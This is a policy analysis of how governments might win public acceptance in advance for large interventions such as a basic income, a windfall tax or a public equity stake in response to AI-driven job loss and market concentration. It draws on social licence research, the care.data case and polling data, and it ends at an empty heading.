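# Building public legitimacy in advance for large interventions after AI-driven economic shocks

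## Shocks, interventions and public legitimacy

Governments sometimes want to take measures in a crisis that most voters would normally reject. Building legitimacy in advance means trying to win acceptance for such measures before the crisis arrives. Interest in doing this for artificial intelligence (AI) is recent. According to the Brookings Institution framework *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), AI's effect on work was barely on the US policy agenda until 2026, when election-year politics and public anxiety produced a flurry of proposals. These range from more generous unemployment insurance to taxes on AI use and publicly owned investment funds. Several would move more money or property than democratic governments normally do in peacetime, and few of their backers have said how the public would come to accept them.

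### The two shocks

An AI-driven economic shock is a fast, large change in jobs, incomes or market power caused mainly by the use of AI. It could be mass job loss, in which employers replace workers with AI systems, or stop hiring, faster than people can find comparable work. It could also be concentration, in which a few companies that own the leading AI systems and the computing equipment behind them collect most of the gains and the influence that comes with that wealth.

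*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict, citing a study by two research and policy groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the gap comes mostly from companies not hiring rather than laying people off. They also warn that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may account for part of it.

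The headline US figures do not yet show mass unemployment. The jobless rate fell to 4 per cent in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), although payrolls shrank by 6,000 when economists had expected a gain of 86,000. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months. He said that, with net immigration close to zero, this is enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising.

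Economists dispute how much of the weakness AI has caused, and the available counts do not settle the question. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Using its own model, the bank estimated the net drag in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. It also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

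The share of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely from month to month. It was about 40 per cent of announced cuts in May 2026 and about 3 per cent in October. In November, employers announced 75,321 cuts, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026), and blamed AI for 28 per cent of them (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). The technology cannot have changed enough in six months to explain these swings, but companies can change how they explain their layoffs. Critics accuse some of "AI washing", or using AI to cover for earlier over-hiring.

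Studies using academic methods also disagree about how AI affects employment. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. In the most exposed occupations, real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023, with the losses concentrated among low earners, but they detected no effect on employment. Stanford researchers found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, according to Tawil's (2026) summary for the Carnegie Endowment, *The AI Labor Debate*. Both results may be right, since job losses among the youngest workers may not show up in an occupation's total employment.

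This makes policy harder to design and defend. A programme for "workers displaced by AI" needs some way to identify them, but when the shock takes the form of jobs never advertised and raises never given, it is not obvious who has been harmed. Opponents of a costly measure will say, with some evidence, that AI is not the cause.

Concentration is easier to see. Bianco (2026) calculates in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, in October 2026. Among the past booms Bianco compared, only the nineteenth-century railroads reached a higher share. The list is generous, since it includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Also, share prices measure the earnings investors expect, which are only loosely related to a company's power over anyone. Brookings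 gives a much shorter list of companies that dominate the development of AI and its infrastructure: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and Nvidia.

The two shocks can make each other worse. Governments tax wages more heavily and effectively than capital, so a shift of income from workers to AI companies could shrink public revenue just as more people need support. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) describes this as a medium-term risk. The public also links the two shocks. In the spring of 2026, Meta laid off thousands of staff, citing a pivot to AI, shortly after creating a pay scheme that could bring six top executives nearly $1 billion a year.

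### Large interventions and the consent they need

A large intervention is a state measure that moves income, property or control on a scale outside ordinary policy, such as mass income support, a special tax on AI profits or public ownership of an AI company. Retraining grants and hiring credits do not qualify.

These measures differ greatly in how much public consent they need, mostly because of four features. The first is who loses, and whether the loss is spread thinly across everyone or falls heavily on a group able to fight back. The second is coercion, since a subsidy that people may ignore needs less consent than an order to hand over property. The third is reversibility, because people will tolerate an experiment they can end more readily than a change they are stuck with. The fourth is how long the measure takes to build, since a slow one has to keep its support through elections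 and changes of government.

| Measure | Who loses | Coercion | Ease of undoing | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefit | Taxpayers or contributing employers, thinly | Low | High; it can lapse on a set date | Weeks to months |
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers, thinly | Low | High | Months to a few years |
| Basic income | Higher taxpayers; perhaps people on benefits it replaces | Moderate, through taxation | High in law, low once households rely on it | Years |
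| Windfall tax | Shareholders of a few companies | High, but limited to money | Moderate | Months |
| Public equity stake | Shareholders if the state takes it, taxpayers if the state buys it | Low to very high | Moderate | Months to acquire, decades to spread ownership |
| Forced breakup | Owners and managers; some customers | Very high | Very low | Years |

The placings are judgements, and design can shift any of them. A small basic income that replaces nothing has few losers.

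Extending unemployment benefits requires the least advance work because the offices and records already exist and people are used to the program. Delivery can still fail. According to AI Frontiers, a lack of payment systems slowed relief in many countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. A government that cannot get money out on time will lose goodwill, even if the measure was popular.

Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. The United States ran a small version for older workers hurt by import competition. AI Frontiers reports that it raised their probability of employment by 8 to 17 per cent and largely paid for itself through extra tax and lower benefit spending. If that held at scale, almost nobody would lose from the policy and need persuading to accept it. But the scheme worked in an economy where other jobs existed, and wage insurance does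 little for someone who cannot find a new job at any wage.

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone with no work requirement, and its cost is itself a political issue. Paying $1,000 a month to some 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year before any savings elsewhere, compared with total federal spending of roughly $7 trillion in 2025. AI Frontiers notes that such a payment needs permanent political will because each new government can reopen the question.

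A windfall tax on AI companies, a special levy on profits they owe largely to circumstance, may reduce the retirement savings of voters who favour it as well as the wealth of a few rich owners. A Bloomberg review of more than 70 pension funds found that about 44 per cent of their share investments, some $610 billion, were in technology, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026). The same article describes a fall in share prices after the November 2026 midterm elections and attributes it to fears that the newly elected Democrats would slow the construction of data centres. A government considering harsher measures should expect a market reaction while it is still making its case.

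A public equity stake gives the state, or a fund acting for citizens, part ownership of AI companies. Buying shares on the open market coerces nobody, but requiring companies to hand them over is close to expropriation, at least to existing owners. Supporters like the idea because a household that owns an asset does not depend on next year's government budget. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue for starting experiments now because spreading ownership widely would take several decades.

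Forcing a company to break up is slow and hard to reverse. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, but the company did not split up until 1984. Once staff, contracts and equipment have been divided, they are difficult to recombine. A breakup therefore needs strong public support when it is decided and lasting support for years before and after, whereas a windfall tax that passes in one budget may need only brief support.

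### Legitimacy, legality and popularity

Legitimacy is the belief that a decision or institution is rightful. Supporters will go along with a measure anyway, so the main test of its legitimacy is whether people who wanted a different outcome accept it. These might be shareholders who have to pay a tax, or workers who fall just outside the cut-off for a benefit.

A measure can be legal without public legitimacy. In 1988 Britain's Parliament passed, by the normal procedure, the community charge, a flat local tax on each adult known as the poll tax. Millions of people refused to pay because they thought it wrong that rich and poor households should owe the same, and the government replaced the tax in 1993.

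Legitimacy is also different from popularity. In the 2000 US presidential election, Al Gore won about half a million more votes than George W. Bush but lost the presidency after the Supreme Court stopped a recount in Florida. Gore said publicly that he strongly disagreed with the ruling but accepted it. Many of his voters thought the court was wrong, but they still accepted Bush's right to govern, paying taxes to his administration and opposing it at the next election.

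Opinion polls measure popularity, which can fall once it is clear what an intervention will cost and who will pay. Legitimacy is what allows the intervention to survive that stage. Brookings similarly calls for political bargains that can outlast terms of office, and gives as examples Social Security, the US public pension, and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people.

### Why the timing is awkward

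Four decades ago, the political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues reach the US national agenda and concluded that a bad condition becomes a "problem" only when enough people believe that somebody must change it. Before a shock, most people have no reason to believe that. Brookings points out that AI's implications for workers were not on the agenda during the 2024 presidential campaign, although both candidates presented themselves as workers' champions. Worry has since spread, and around three-quarters of adults in US surveys now fear that AI will eliminate jobs. But fearing job loss is not the same as having a considered view on who should fund a basic income.

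An economic shock draws attention to the problem but leaves little time to prepare a response. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. If AI follows that pattern, a government could go from mild concern to a flood of claims within months, and would probably have to rely on whatever measures it already had. Wiltshire and Chang, analysts at Australia's Grattan Institute, make this their core argument in *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst*. They think mass displacement is unlikely but want contingency plans so that governments can respond quickly.

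There is a reasonable case for waiting, though recent evidence weakens it. Tawil sorts forecasters into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade, the patient expect a change over several decades, and the excited expect AI to create more work than it destroys. If the patient are right, much of today's preparation would become outdated, and politicians would use up scarce goodwill on a shock that never came in the form they planned for. But the patient view relies heavily on slow adoption, and AI is spreading faster than businesses expected. According to Lichtenberg, a quarter of US workplaces used AI by late 2026, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

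Tawil proposes starting with steps that make sense on any of the forecasts, such as better data and pilots of wage insurance and applied training. This approach is persuasive for measures that are cheap and easy to undo, but much less useful for a breakup or a compulsory equity stake, where a wrong guess does lasting damage. For those interventions, advance work can usefully settle the conditions for acting and the procedure to follow, and leave the decision itself until it is needed.

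### Who might prepare, and in what order

Ministries have the data and staff to draft a workable scheme, but they serve the government of the day. Legislatures can bind future governments to some extent, and they include representatives of the people who would lose. The US Congress is about to pass to Democratic control, and Darrell West of Brookings told Xinhua that the party would probably propose job incentives and more education and training, which are ordinary policies. Political parties can go further by putting a large measure in a manifesto, where voters can reject it.

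Unions are the obvious group to speak for workers, but just under 6 per cent of US private-sector workers belong to one, and Brookings researchers found that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised. AI companies know the technology best and have the most to protect. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework, but people will be suspicious of any plan for taxing or owning AI companies that comes from one of them, whatever its merits. Think tanks, charities and other civil society groups can bring together people whom neither unions nor companies would invite, though they have no power to carry out a plan. Lower levels of government may act sooner than national ones. New York City's comptroller, for example, has already published scenarios for AI's effect on the city's finances.

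Whoever takes the lead, the work falls into a rough sequence:

1. Learn what earns acceptance and what loses it. Research on social licence, the informal and continuing consent of the people an activity affects, is a good place to start.
2. Measure the support that already exists, and see how it holds up when people hear the costs.
3. Estimate the lead time, meaning the interval between starting to prepare a measure and the date by which it must work and have public acceptance.
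4. Choose terms that the public regards as fair, including who pays, who receives and for how long.
5. Decide who draws up the plan and how the people it affects take part.
6. Commit in advance, through published triggers for action, laws that stand ready for a crisis, and pledges.
7. Run trials and deliver some benefits early.
8. Fit the result to the particular shock, since supporting millions of households and confronting a handful of very rich companies call for different plans.

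## What research on social licence shows about earning acceptance

A mining company can hold every legally required permit and still lose its project because people living nearby block the road. The company lacks local acceptance, often called a "social licence to operate". Mostly since about 2014, researchers have studied how people come to accept what a more powerful outsider wants to do near them. They worked mainly on mines, gas wells and forests, so a ministry planning a tax or an income scheme needs to know which findings apply to it.

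### From management theory to mining

*Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (Vanclay, 2026) shows that neither of the two people usually credited with the phrase invented it. Most accounts credit Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, in March 1997. Others credit Henson Moore, who used it in a paper-industry magazine in October 1996, but Moore told Vanclay that he had not invented it. Earlier uses include a Shell director's speech of June 1996 and a doctoral thesis on colleges defended in November 1995. The speakers and writers all used the phrase as though everyone knew it.

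Vanclay's best lead on the origin of "licence to operate" is the Tomorrow's Company Inquiry, which the Royal Society of Arts ran in Britain from 1993 to 1995. The inquiry studied how firms could succeed over the long term, and its final report used the phrase 14 times to mean public confidence in a company's conduct. Mark Goyder, the inquiry's director, told Vanclay that he had heard the idea in 1992 from a former BP managing director, who said it was already in use in the extractive industries. The idea probably spread from oil and mining into general management and then back.

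The early users of the term had a practical aim. Goyder wrote in 1993 that a business that satisfied its community could more easily avoid regulation. In his account, companies with bad reputations had reason to fear government. If we apply the idea to a government, it becomes the one that needs the public's acceptance.

### Four levels of support

Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, consultants to the mining industry, proposed the best-known model of social licence in 2011. Williams and Walton (2013), in *The Social Licence to Operate and Coal Seam Gas Development*, describe the model as a pyramid with four levels of support separated by thresholds.

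At the lowest level of Thomson and Boutilier's model of social licence, people withhold or withdraw it. They move up to acceptance, where they stop objecting, once they see the project as legitimate. That means they see some chance that the company will deal with their concerns and that they will benefit. They move from acceptance to approval when they find the company credible because it listens, keeps its promises and deals fairly. When they come to trust the company, they move from approval to psychological identification, where they see their own future as tied to the project's. They can also move back down.

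"Legitimacy" in this model means little more than that people have been heard and might benefit, which is a lower bar than believing a decision is rightful. The model is still useful for setting a target. Shareholders don't need to identify with a windfall tax, and their acceptance would be a good result. A basic income that every new government can reopen probably needs approval from a large part of the public.

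In *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate*, Boutilier and Thomson explain that they based their model of social licence on one mine, where they studied levels of acceptance over 15 years. They then surveyed the mine's stakeholders on a five-point scale and revised the model's three thresholds into four factors.

| Factor | What people perceive | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic legitimacy | The project benefits them | Most withhold or withdraw the licence |
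| Socio-political legitimacy | The project helps the region, respects local life and meets their idea of fairness | Approval is less likely |
| Interactional trust | Managers listen, respond, keep promises and give as well as take | Approval is less likely, and rare if socio-political legitimacy is missing too |
| Institutionalised trust | The company and the organisations that represent local people have a lasting regard for each other's interests | Identification is unlikely |

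In *A Measure of the Social License to Operate* (2017), Boutilier later reduced the survey to 12 agree-or-disagree statements after testing it on mining and infrastructure projects in several countries. People's answers to the statements are highly consistent with one another, which is evidence that the statements measure one thing, but weaker evidence that people move up the pyramid's levels in order.

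### What moves people between levels

Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, followed a community in an Australian mining region over time to look for the causes of acceptance. They asked residents about the mine's harm to social infrastructure (the services and facilities a town shares), their contact with company staff, how fairly the company dealt with them, their trust in the company and their acceptance of the mine.

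They analysed the answers with path analysis, which estimates several regression equations together so that a researcher can separate a factor's direct effect from the effect it has by changing another factor. If a one-point rise in perceived fairness goes with a rise of *a* points in trust, and a one-point rise in trust goes with a rise of *b* points in acceptance, the indirect effect of fairness on acceptance is *a* × *b*.

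Harm to infrastructure, the quality of contact and procedural fairness all affected residents' acceptance of a company through their trust in it. According to *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023), fairness mattered more to residents than harm to infrastructure. A company that built a clinic but treated residents high-handedly could therefore gain less acceptance than one that built nothing but treated them fairly.

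However, people who already trust a company may judge its procedures fair because they trust it, and Stuart and colleagues accept that trust and perceived fairness influence each other. Following residents over time reduces this problem but does not remove it, since the researchers did not control who was treated fairly.

Other studies had similar results. Williams and Walton report that when Moffat and others studied the gas industry in Queensland's Surat Basin in 2011, trust was the only consistent predictor of acceptance. In a master's thesis, *On granting a social license to operate*, Kleene (2020) repeated Moffat and Zhang's analysis near a mine in southern Portugal and found the same pattern. Kleene criticised how they had measured impacts, and so separated good effects from bad ones. The good effects had more influence.

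That last result bears on whether a government can buy acceptance. Boutilier and Thomson think economic benefit can win the lowest level of support without trust, while Moffat and Zhang's results suggest that trust is central to acceptance. Both could be true if a payment stops people objecting for a while, but their response when it is late or smaller than they expected depends on trust. Nobody has tested this for an income scheme.

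### How one person reaches a judgement

Stuart and colleagues reviewed 37 works and combined them into a model of how an individual decides, which they present as a basis for later tests.

People first gather information from experience, neighbours, technical reports, the media, courts and government. Bad news influences them more than good news, and it can change their behaviour even when they distrust the source. They then use this information to form an impression of the organisation and of what everyone else thinks of it.

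People then process these impressions with as little effort as they can. Adopting what looks like the majority view takes the least effort. Sorting the newcomer into a familiar category takes somewhat more, so people judge a new mining company by the reputation of the last one. Weighing the project on its merits takes the most, and people do it when they have the motive, knowledge and time. Support for a measure that does not yet exist may therefore reflect little thought, and the first concrete detail could change it.

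People then judge the project's legitimacy and whether to trust the organisation behind it. They judge legitimacy by whether the project makes sense, whether it benefits them, and whether its results and procedures are right. Trust depends on whether the organisation seems able, well-meaning and honest, and on how vulnerable they feel, because more vulnerable people need more trust before they will rely on someone else. If this holds for governments, a worker would need more trust in the same ministry after a layoff than before it, which is a good reason to start early.

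Finally, the person decides whether to act. Someone who expects punishment, ridicule or no result will keep quiet, and the project will go ahead without a social licence. Stuart and colleagues call this an uncoupling of judgement and outcome. The reverse can also happen, when a project that local people wanted stops because prices fell. They add that people are more likely to reject a project before its approval than after it starts, because refusing is easier then. Planners can therefore hear objections more easily while a scheme is a draft than once it is running, and those who want honest answers should ask while they can still change the plan.

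### The critics and the defence

John Owen and Deanna Kemp argued in 2013 that the idea of social licence came from risk management and kept that field's purpose. A company that thinks this way assesses its neighbours as a risk to its business. It also treats "the community" as having a single view, although a farmer with gas wells on the land and a shopkeeper in town want different things. What people think of the company then matters more to it than what it has done for them. Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012) come close to conceding the link to risk management, writing that measuring the licence amounts to measuring the social and political risks that stakeholders present.

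A related criticism is that if a licence matters only because people can stop a project, those who lack that power have no licence to withdraw. Stuart and colleagues note that some companies claim a licence after limiting debate to local issues and marginalising dissenters. Even a well-meaning company can overlook people. In 1996 the deputy chairman of BHP admitted that the mining company had not paid enough attention to the group worst hit by sediment from its Ok Tedi mine in Papua New Guinea.

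In *Social Licence to Operate*, Murrey, Jackson and Volonterio (2023) examined nine influential works and traced their writers' ties to mining companies. They conclude that the term "social licence" helps make extraction look natural and agreed, while companies still sanction violence against opponents. They argue that it disguises coercion and narrows what communities feel able to demand. Their paper, which they call a thought piece, is conceptual and does not compare dissent in places where companies used the phrase with dissent where they did not.

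Vanclay defends the term "social licence" but treats it as a metaphor that nobody should measure. He argues that communities grant the licence and companies cannot declare that they have it. In his view, protest shows that there is no licence, but a lack of protest does not show that there is one. Morrison (2014), in *The Social License*, likewise holds that no organisation can award itself a licence, and that its absence is much easier to see than its presence. Other defenders tie the idea to free, prior and informed consent, the principle that Indigenous peoples may agree to a project or refuse it before it begins.

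This answers the charge of misuse well but doesn't solve the problem of power. A legal right to refuse protects people whatever it is called, but people without one depend on the restraint of whoever uses the metaphor. On measurement, a government can take a position between Vanclay's and Boutilier's by surveying trust and perceived fairness and treating a fall as a warning, without claiming that a good score amounts to consent.

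### From a mine to a state

Stuart and colleagues say a company needs a legal, a political and a social licence. A mining company gets the first two from the state. A government that takes a stake in an AI company writes its own law and gives its own political approval, so it has no outside check on either unless courts, auditors and opposition parties provide it.

A state can also compel people to comply, which can hide their objections. A mine's managers notice when villagers block a road, but a government still collects the money when households pay a tax they think unjust, and it may learn of their anger as late as Britain did with the poll tax. Dependence can mislead a government in the same way. Stuart and colleagues report that people who rely on an organisation for their needs are more willing to accept its harmful effects. Recipients of a basic income with no other earnings might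 therefore put up with intrusive checks that they would reject if they had a choice.

Elections give citizens a regular, peaceful way to remove the people in charge, which most neighbours of a mine lack. But they are a poor way to judge a single measure, because each vote covers everything a government does and may come years after the decision. A party has a better claim to consent if it pledged the measure in its manifesto before the shock.

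Most people cannot leave a country to escape a policy, which makes their silence even harder to interpret. Owners of capital can often move some of their money, and this creates the greatest difficulty in applying social licence to government policy. Near a mine, the people who bear the harm are usually weaker than the company. The heaviest losers from a windfall tax or a breakup are a handful of the richest companies in the world. If a licence belongs to whoever can halt a project, these companies hold a veto. A government has to hear them and apply the same rules to them as to everyone else, but it cannot let their refusal decide the matter. Social licence theory has no rule for distinguishing their refusal from that of a community near a mine. The broader idea of legitimacy works better here because it does not require the losers to agree.

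Good contact with a company usually means meeting its staff, but a minister cannot meet everyone in a country of 50 million. There is some evidence that fairness still matters at a national scale. *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, by Zhang, Moffat and colleagues, linked public trust in the mining industry in Australia, China and Chile to fair sharing of its benefits, fair procedure and confidence in the bodies that govern it. Earlier work had concentrated on people living near mines, so *National level paths to the mining industry’s Social Licence to Operate* tested a path model on a 2016 survey of 1,091 Finns. How local and national acceptance influence each other remains unknown, according to *Exploring scale in social licence to operate*. A scheme with steady national support could still fail in the towns that lose most.

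### care.data, a scheme with legal authority and no licence

England's care.data scheme was close to a test of social licence. In 2013 NHS England, which leads the country's health service, planned to copy data from general practitioners' records into a central database and link them to hospital records for research and planning. A 2012 act allowed the Health and Social Care Information Centre to require the data from doctors without each patient's consent, though ministers promised that patients could opt out.

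In January 2014 NHS England sent households across England a leaflet that did not mention care.data by name and contained no opt-out form. In a BBC poll the following month, fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. Doctors' organisations complained that patients did not understand the plan, and in February NHS England postponed it. Days later the *Daily Telegraph* reported that a society of actuaries had obtained 13 years of hospital records covering 47 million patients, for work on insurance. The Information Centre's predecessor had supplied those records before care.data existed, but people had little reason to distinguish that release from the new plan.

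The Information Centre then admitted in 2015 that it had not acted on the objections of about 700,000 patients. The government closed the scheme in July 2016 without building the database. When it tried a similar collection in 2021, more than a million people opted out in about a month, and it postponed that one too.

Pam Carter, Graeme Laurie and Mary Dixon-Woods, writing in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2015, attributed the programme's failure to the lack of a social licence. The programme gave people weak grounds for trust, and it was unclear whether it served the public good. It also broke with patients' expectation that their own doctors would keep their records confidential, as they always had. NHS England had in effect relied on patients' trust in their doctors without first persuading either group.

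The lesson from this case is limited because patients could easily refuse, which made their refusal visible, and the health service could drop the plan without an immediate crisis. A compulsory tax has no opt-out form, and a government may feel unable to withdraw one during mass job loss. Such a measure could have the same defects, and they could stay hidden for longer.

### A checklist for governments

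The following points hold for a state as well as for a mine, with changes where the state's powers require them.

- List the people who will bear the measure's costs but could not stop it. Ask them directly, in private if they have reason to fear speaking, and do not count their silence as agreement.
- For those who could stop it, such as large companies, aim for acceptance of the procedure. Publish what they asked for and what they got.
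- Tell each group what it will gain or lose, in terms that its members can check against their own payslip or bill.
- Find out who will explain the measure to people in practice. If it is doctors, employers or benefit-office staff, win them over before the public announcement.
- Disclose the most embarrassing fact about the scheme, including what its predecessors did, before a newspaper finds it.
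- Make only promises that the responsible office can already carry out, and test the opt-out or appeal route with real cases.
- Give a body outside the government's control the power to report on whether the scheme keeps to its rules.
- Decide in advance what would count as refusal, such as a set number of appeals or a professional body's withdrawal, and who must then pause the measure.
- Repeat the soundings after launch, when people know what the measure costs them.

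## Measuring the support that already exists

Anyone preparing a large intervention needs a baseline measure of public support to compare with later ones. For AI, that baseline looks high. In 2026 US pollsters found majorities for retraining displaced workers, for taxing AI companies and even for taking half of those companies' stock. Some of that support would not last through a real campaign, and a percentage in favour doesn't show which. Researchers have four main ways to examine support more closely, and all of them can mislead.

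### Four instruments

A plain poll counts how many people in a sample favour a proposal. It is cheap and easy to repeat in the same words, which makes it the best way to follow a trend. But it records a first reaction to a phrase, and most people have never thought about, for instance, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) until a pollster brings it up. *AI Governance*, a report by the AI policy group Fathom, warns that standard polling tends to find "areas of easy agreement". Fathom wanted to avoid this in its own 2026 survey of Americans, but every workforce policy it tested still won a majority, from retraining at 84 per cent to a fund sharing AI wealth with the public at 71 per cent.

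Wording matters a great deal in plain polls. In December 2025 the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,265 Americans whether things in their country are "rigged for the elite" or "mostly fair for everyone" who works hard. Sixty-four per cent chose the first description and 26 per cent the second. Respondents who thought both that the rich have unfair advantages and that hard work pays had to choose one or answer "not sure".

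In a poll after arguments, people read the case for and against a policy before they answer. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* describes a long version used by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, in which respondents read a short briefing, rate arguments from both sides and then say what their elected officials should do. When the program asked about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, majorities found the arguments on both sides convincing, and 74 per cent still favoured the treaty. People can find an objection convincing and still support the policy, which a poll that asked only whether they supported it would not show.

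The weakness of this method is that the pollster writes both cases and gives them equal space, while in a real campaign one side may have ten times the money and repeat a single damaging line for months. The respondents also end up better informed than the voters they represent. A good score means the public could come to support the measure if it heard a fair debate.

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between scenarios whose features, such as the number of jobs lost and the change in prices, vary at random. This randomization lets researchers separate the effect of each feature. They usually report the average marginal component effect, which is how often people choose scenarios with a given feature, minus how often they choose scenarios with a comparison value, averaged over all the other features. If people chose scenarios with falling prices 60 per cent of the time and scenarios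 with rising prices 40 per cent of the time, the effect of falling rather than rising prices would be 20 percentage points.

Asking people to choose between scenarios forces them to make trade-offs, and it may reveal priorities they would be embarrassed to state. But the size of an effect depends on the range the researchers chose. A 20 per cent change in prices will probably look more important than a 1 per cent change in jobs, even if people care more about jobs. An effect of 20 points also doesn't mean that a majority would accept any of the scenarios, and an average can hide a minority that feels strongly the other way.

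A behavioural measure records actions that take a little effort or money, such as signing a petition, donating or writing to a representative, and is the best evidence of how much people care. It tends to understate support, because people who want a policy may not sign a petition if they dislike giving a website their details or expect the petition to achieve nothing. A low count therefore doesn't prove that the people who expressed support in a survey were insincere.

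### Seventy-nine policies and the arguments against them

The largest AI survey of this kind comes from the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), a US policy group, and Blue Rose Research. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) covers 79 economic policies, from wage insurance to a national wealth fund. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy and then chose to support or oppose it, with no undecided option.

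After the arguments, net support (the percentage in favour minus the percentage against) was positive for 61 of the 79 policies. It was 15 points or more for 48 of them and about 40 points or more for the top dozen. With no undecided answers, a score of +40 means 70 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against, and a score of +15 means 57.5 per cent in favour and 42.5 per cent against. A policy at +15 therefore loses its majority if about one supporter in eight changes sides.

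Labour-market and workforce policies had the most support, well ahead of taxes, income support, and ownership and governance. Respondents particularly liked retraining, compensation for workers harmed by automation, and training or care work funded by progressive taxes. They also favoured making AI companies responsible for disruption. CSAIP calls the tax and ownership proposals the least familiar. The order of support is a problem for anyone planning a large intervention, because most such measures belong to the three less popular groups, while retraining is ordinary policy.

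The results also suggest that mentioning AI may reduce support. Of the 48 policies that mentioned it, 31 had majority support, compared with 30 of the 31 that did not. The second figure assumes that CSAIP counted majorities for the AI policies after the arguments, as it did for the full list. People may distrust anything with AI in the title, or the AI policies may have been newer and less familiar than the ordinary ones that CSAIP included as a baseline. Either way, a ministry might find it easier to win support for helping everyone who loses a job than for helping only those whom AI displaced, and it would not have to prove which job losses AI caused.

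Blue Rose is not neutral here. Its pollster David Shor helped found CSAIP, according to the group's launch post, *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity*. The post describes a team with liberal and progressive backgrounds that wants to find ideas with broad public backing and lobby Congress to adopt them. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives money from technology companies, calls an earlier Blue Rose survey a Democratic messaging document. It points to the survey's last slide, which identifies the AI rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats".

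CSAIP deserves credit for including opposing arguments in its August survey, reporting that some policies failed, and saying openly that some policies big enough for the problem would struggle to win support. If a ministry were using the survey as evidence, I would still question the strength of the opposing arguments. CSAIP calls them "strong" in one place and "very short" in another, and a well-funded opponent could probably produce something better than a single sentence from a sympathetic pollster. A ministry could repeat the survey and let opponents write their own arguments. It should also check that the policy labels are clear. One reader asked CSAIP what "Guaranteed Health Coverage (Public Option)" meant, since the two halves describe different policies.

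### Half the stock of the AI companies

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that 69 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to hand half their stock to the public. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, credited the story to CNBC, but the number comes from Verasight, a survey company founded by academic researchers. Verasight paid for the poll itself and interviewed 1,690 US adults in June. It recruits its panel through random postal addresses, random text messages and online advertising, and weights the answers to match the population.

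Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) explains that the company randomly gave respondents one of two versions of a question about a proposed AI wealth fund. One version credited the proposal to Senator Bernie Sanders, and the other left out his name. *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a post on a university mailing list, reproduces the Sanders version. It describes a recent bill of his that would require AI companies to put half their shares into a fund "owned by the American public", and asks people whether they are for or against it.

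The 69 per cent comes from the version without Sanders. With his name, support was 64 per cent, although strong support was three points higher. Among Republicans, support was 59 per cent without his name and 48 per cent with it. Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample, but only about 845 people saw each version. That makes the margin about 4 points for each group and between 5 and 6 for the gap between them, so the overall 5-point drop could be chance. The Republican drop is stronger evidence that his name reduced support, though it is based on a few hundred answers.

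The question describes the benefit but omits the drawbacks. Respondents did not learn whether shareholders would receive compensation, who would vote the shares or what might happen to their own pensions. Schena (2026) points out that a real fund would involve many hard choices. The press also used different terms from the survey, with headlines about "forcing" companies and a "sovereign wealth fund", while respondents read about a fund that the American public would own.

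If everyone who did not support the transfer opposed it, 69 per cent support would mean 31 per cent opposition and net support of +38. If a fifth of the supporters then switched sides after hearing the objections, support would fall by 13.8 points to about 55 per cent, opposition would rise to about 45 per cent, and net support would fall to about +10. Net support falls by twice the number of points that switch, because each person who switches leaves one side and joins the other.

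The majority would disappear if just over 27 per cent of supporters switched. Arguments can also win people over, and if one in ten of the original opponents moved the other way, net support would recover from +10 to about +17. For the Sanders version, which 64 per cent backed, losing a fifth of supporters would leave net support of about +2, and losing 22 per cent would end the majority. The Verasight poll did not test objections, so it provides no basis for choosing between these cases.

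### Where basic income stands

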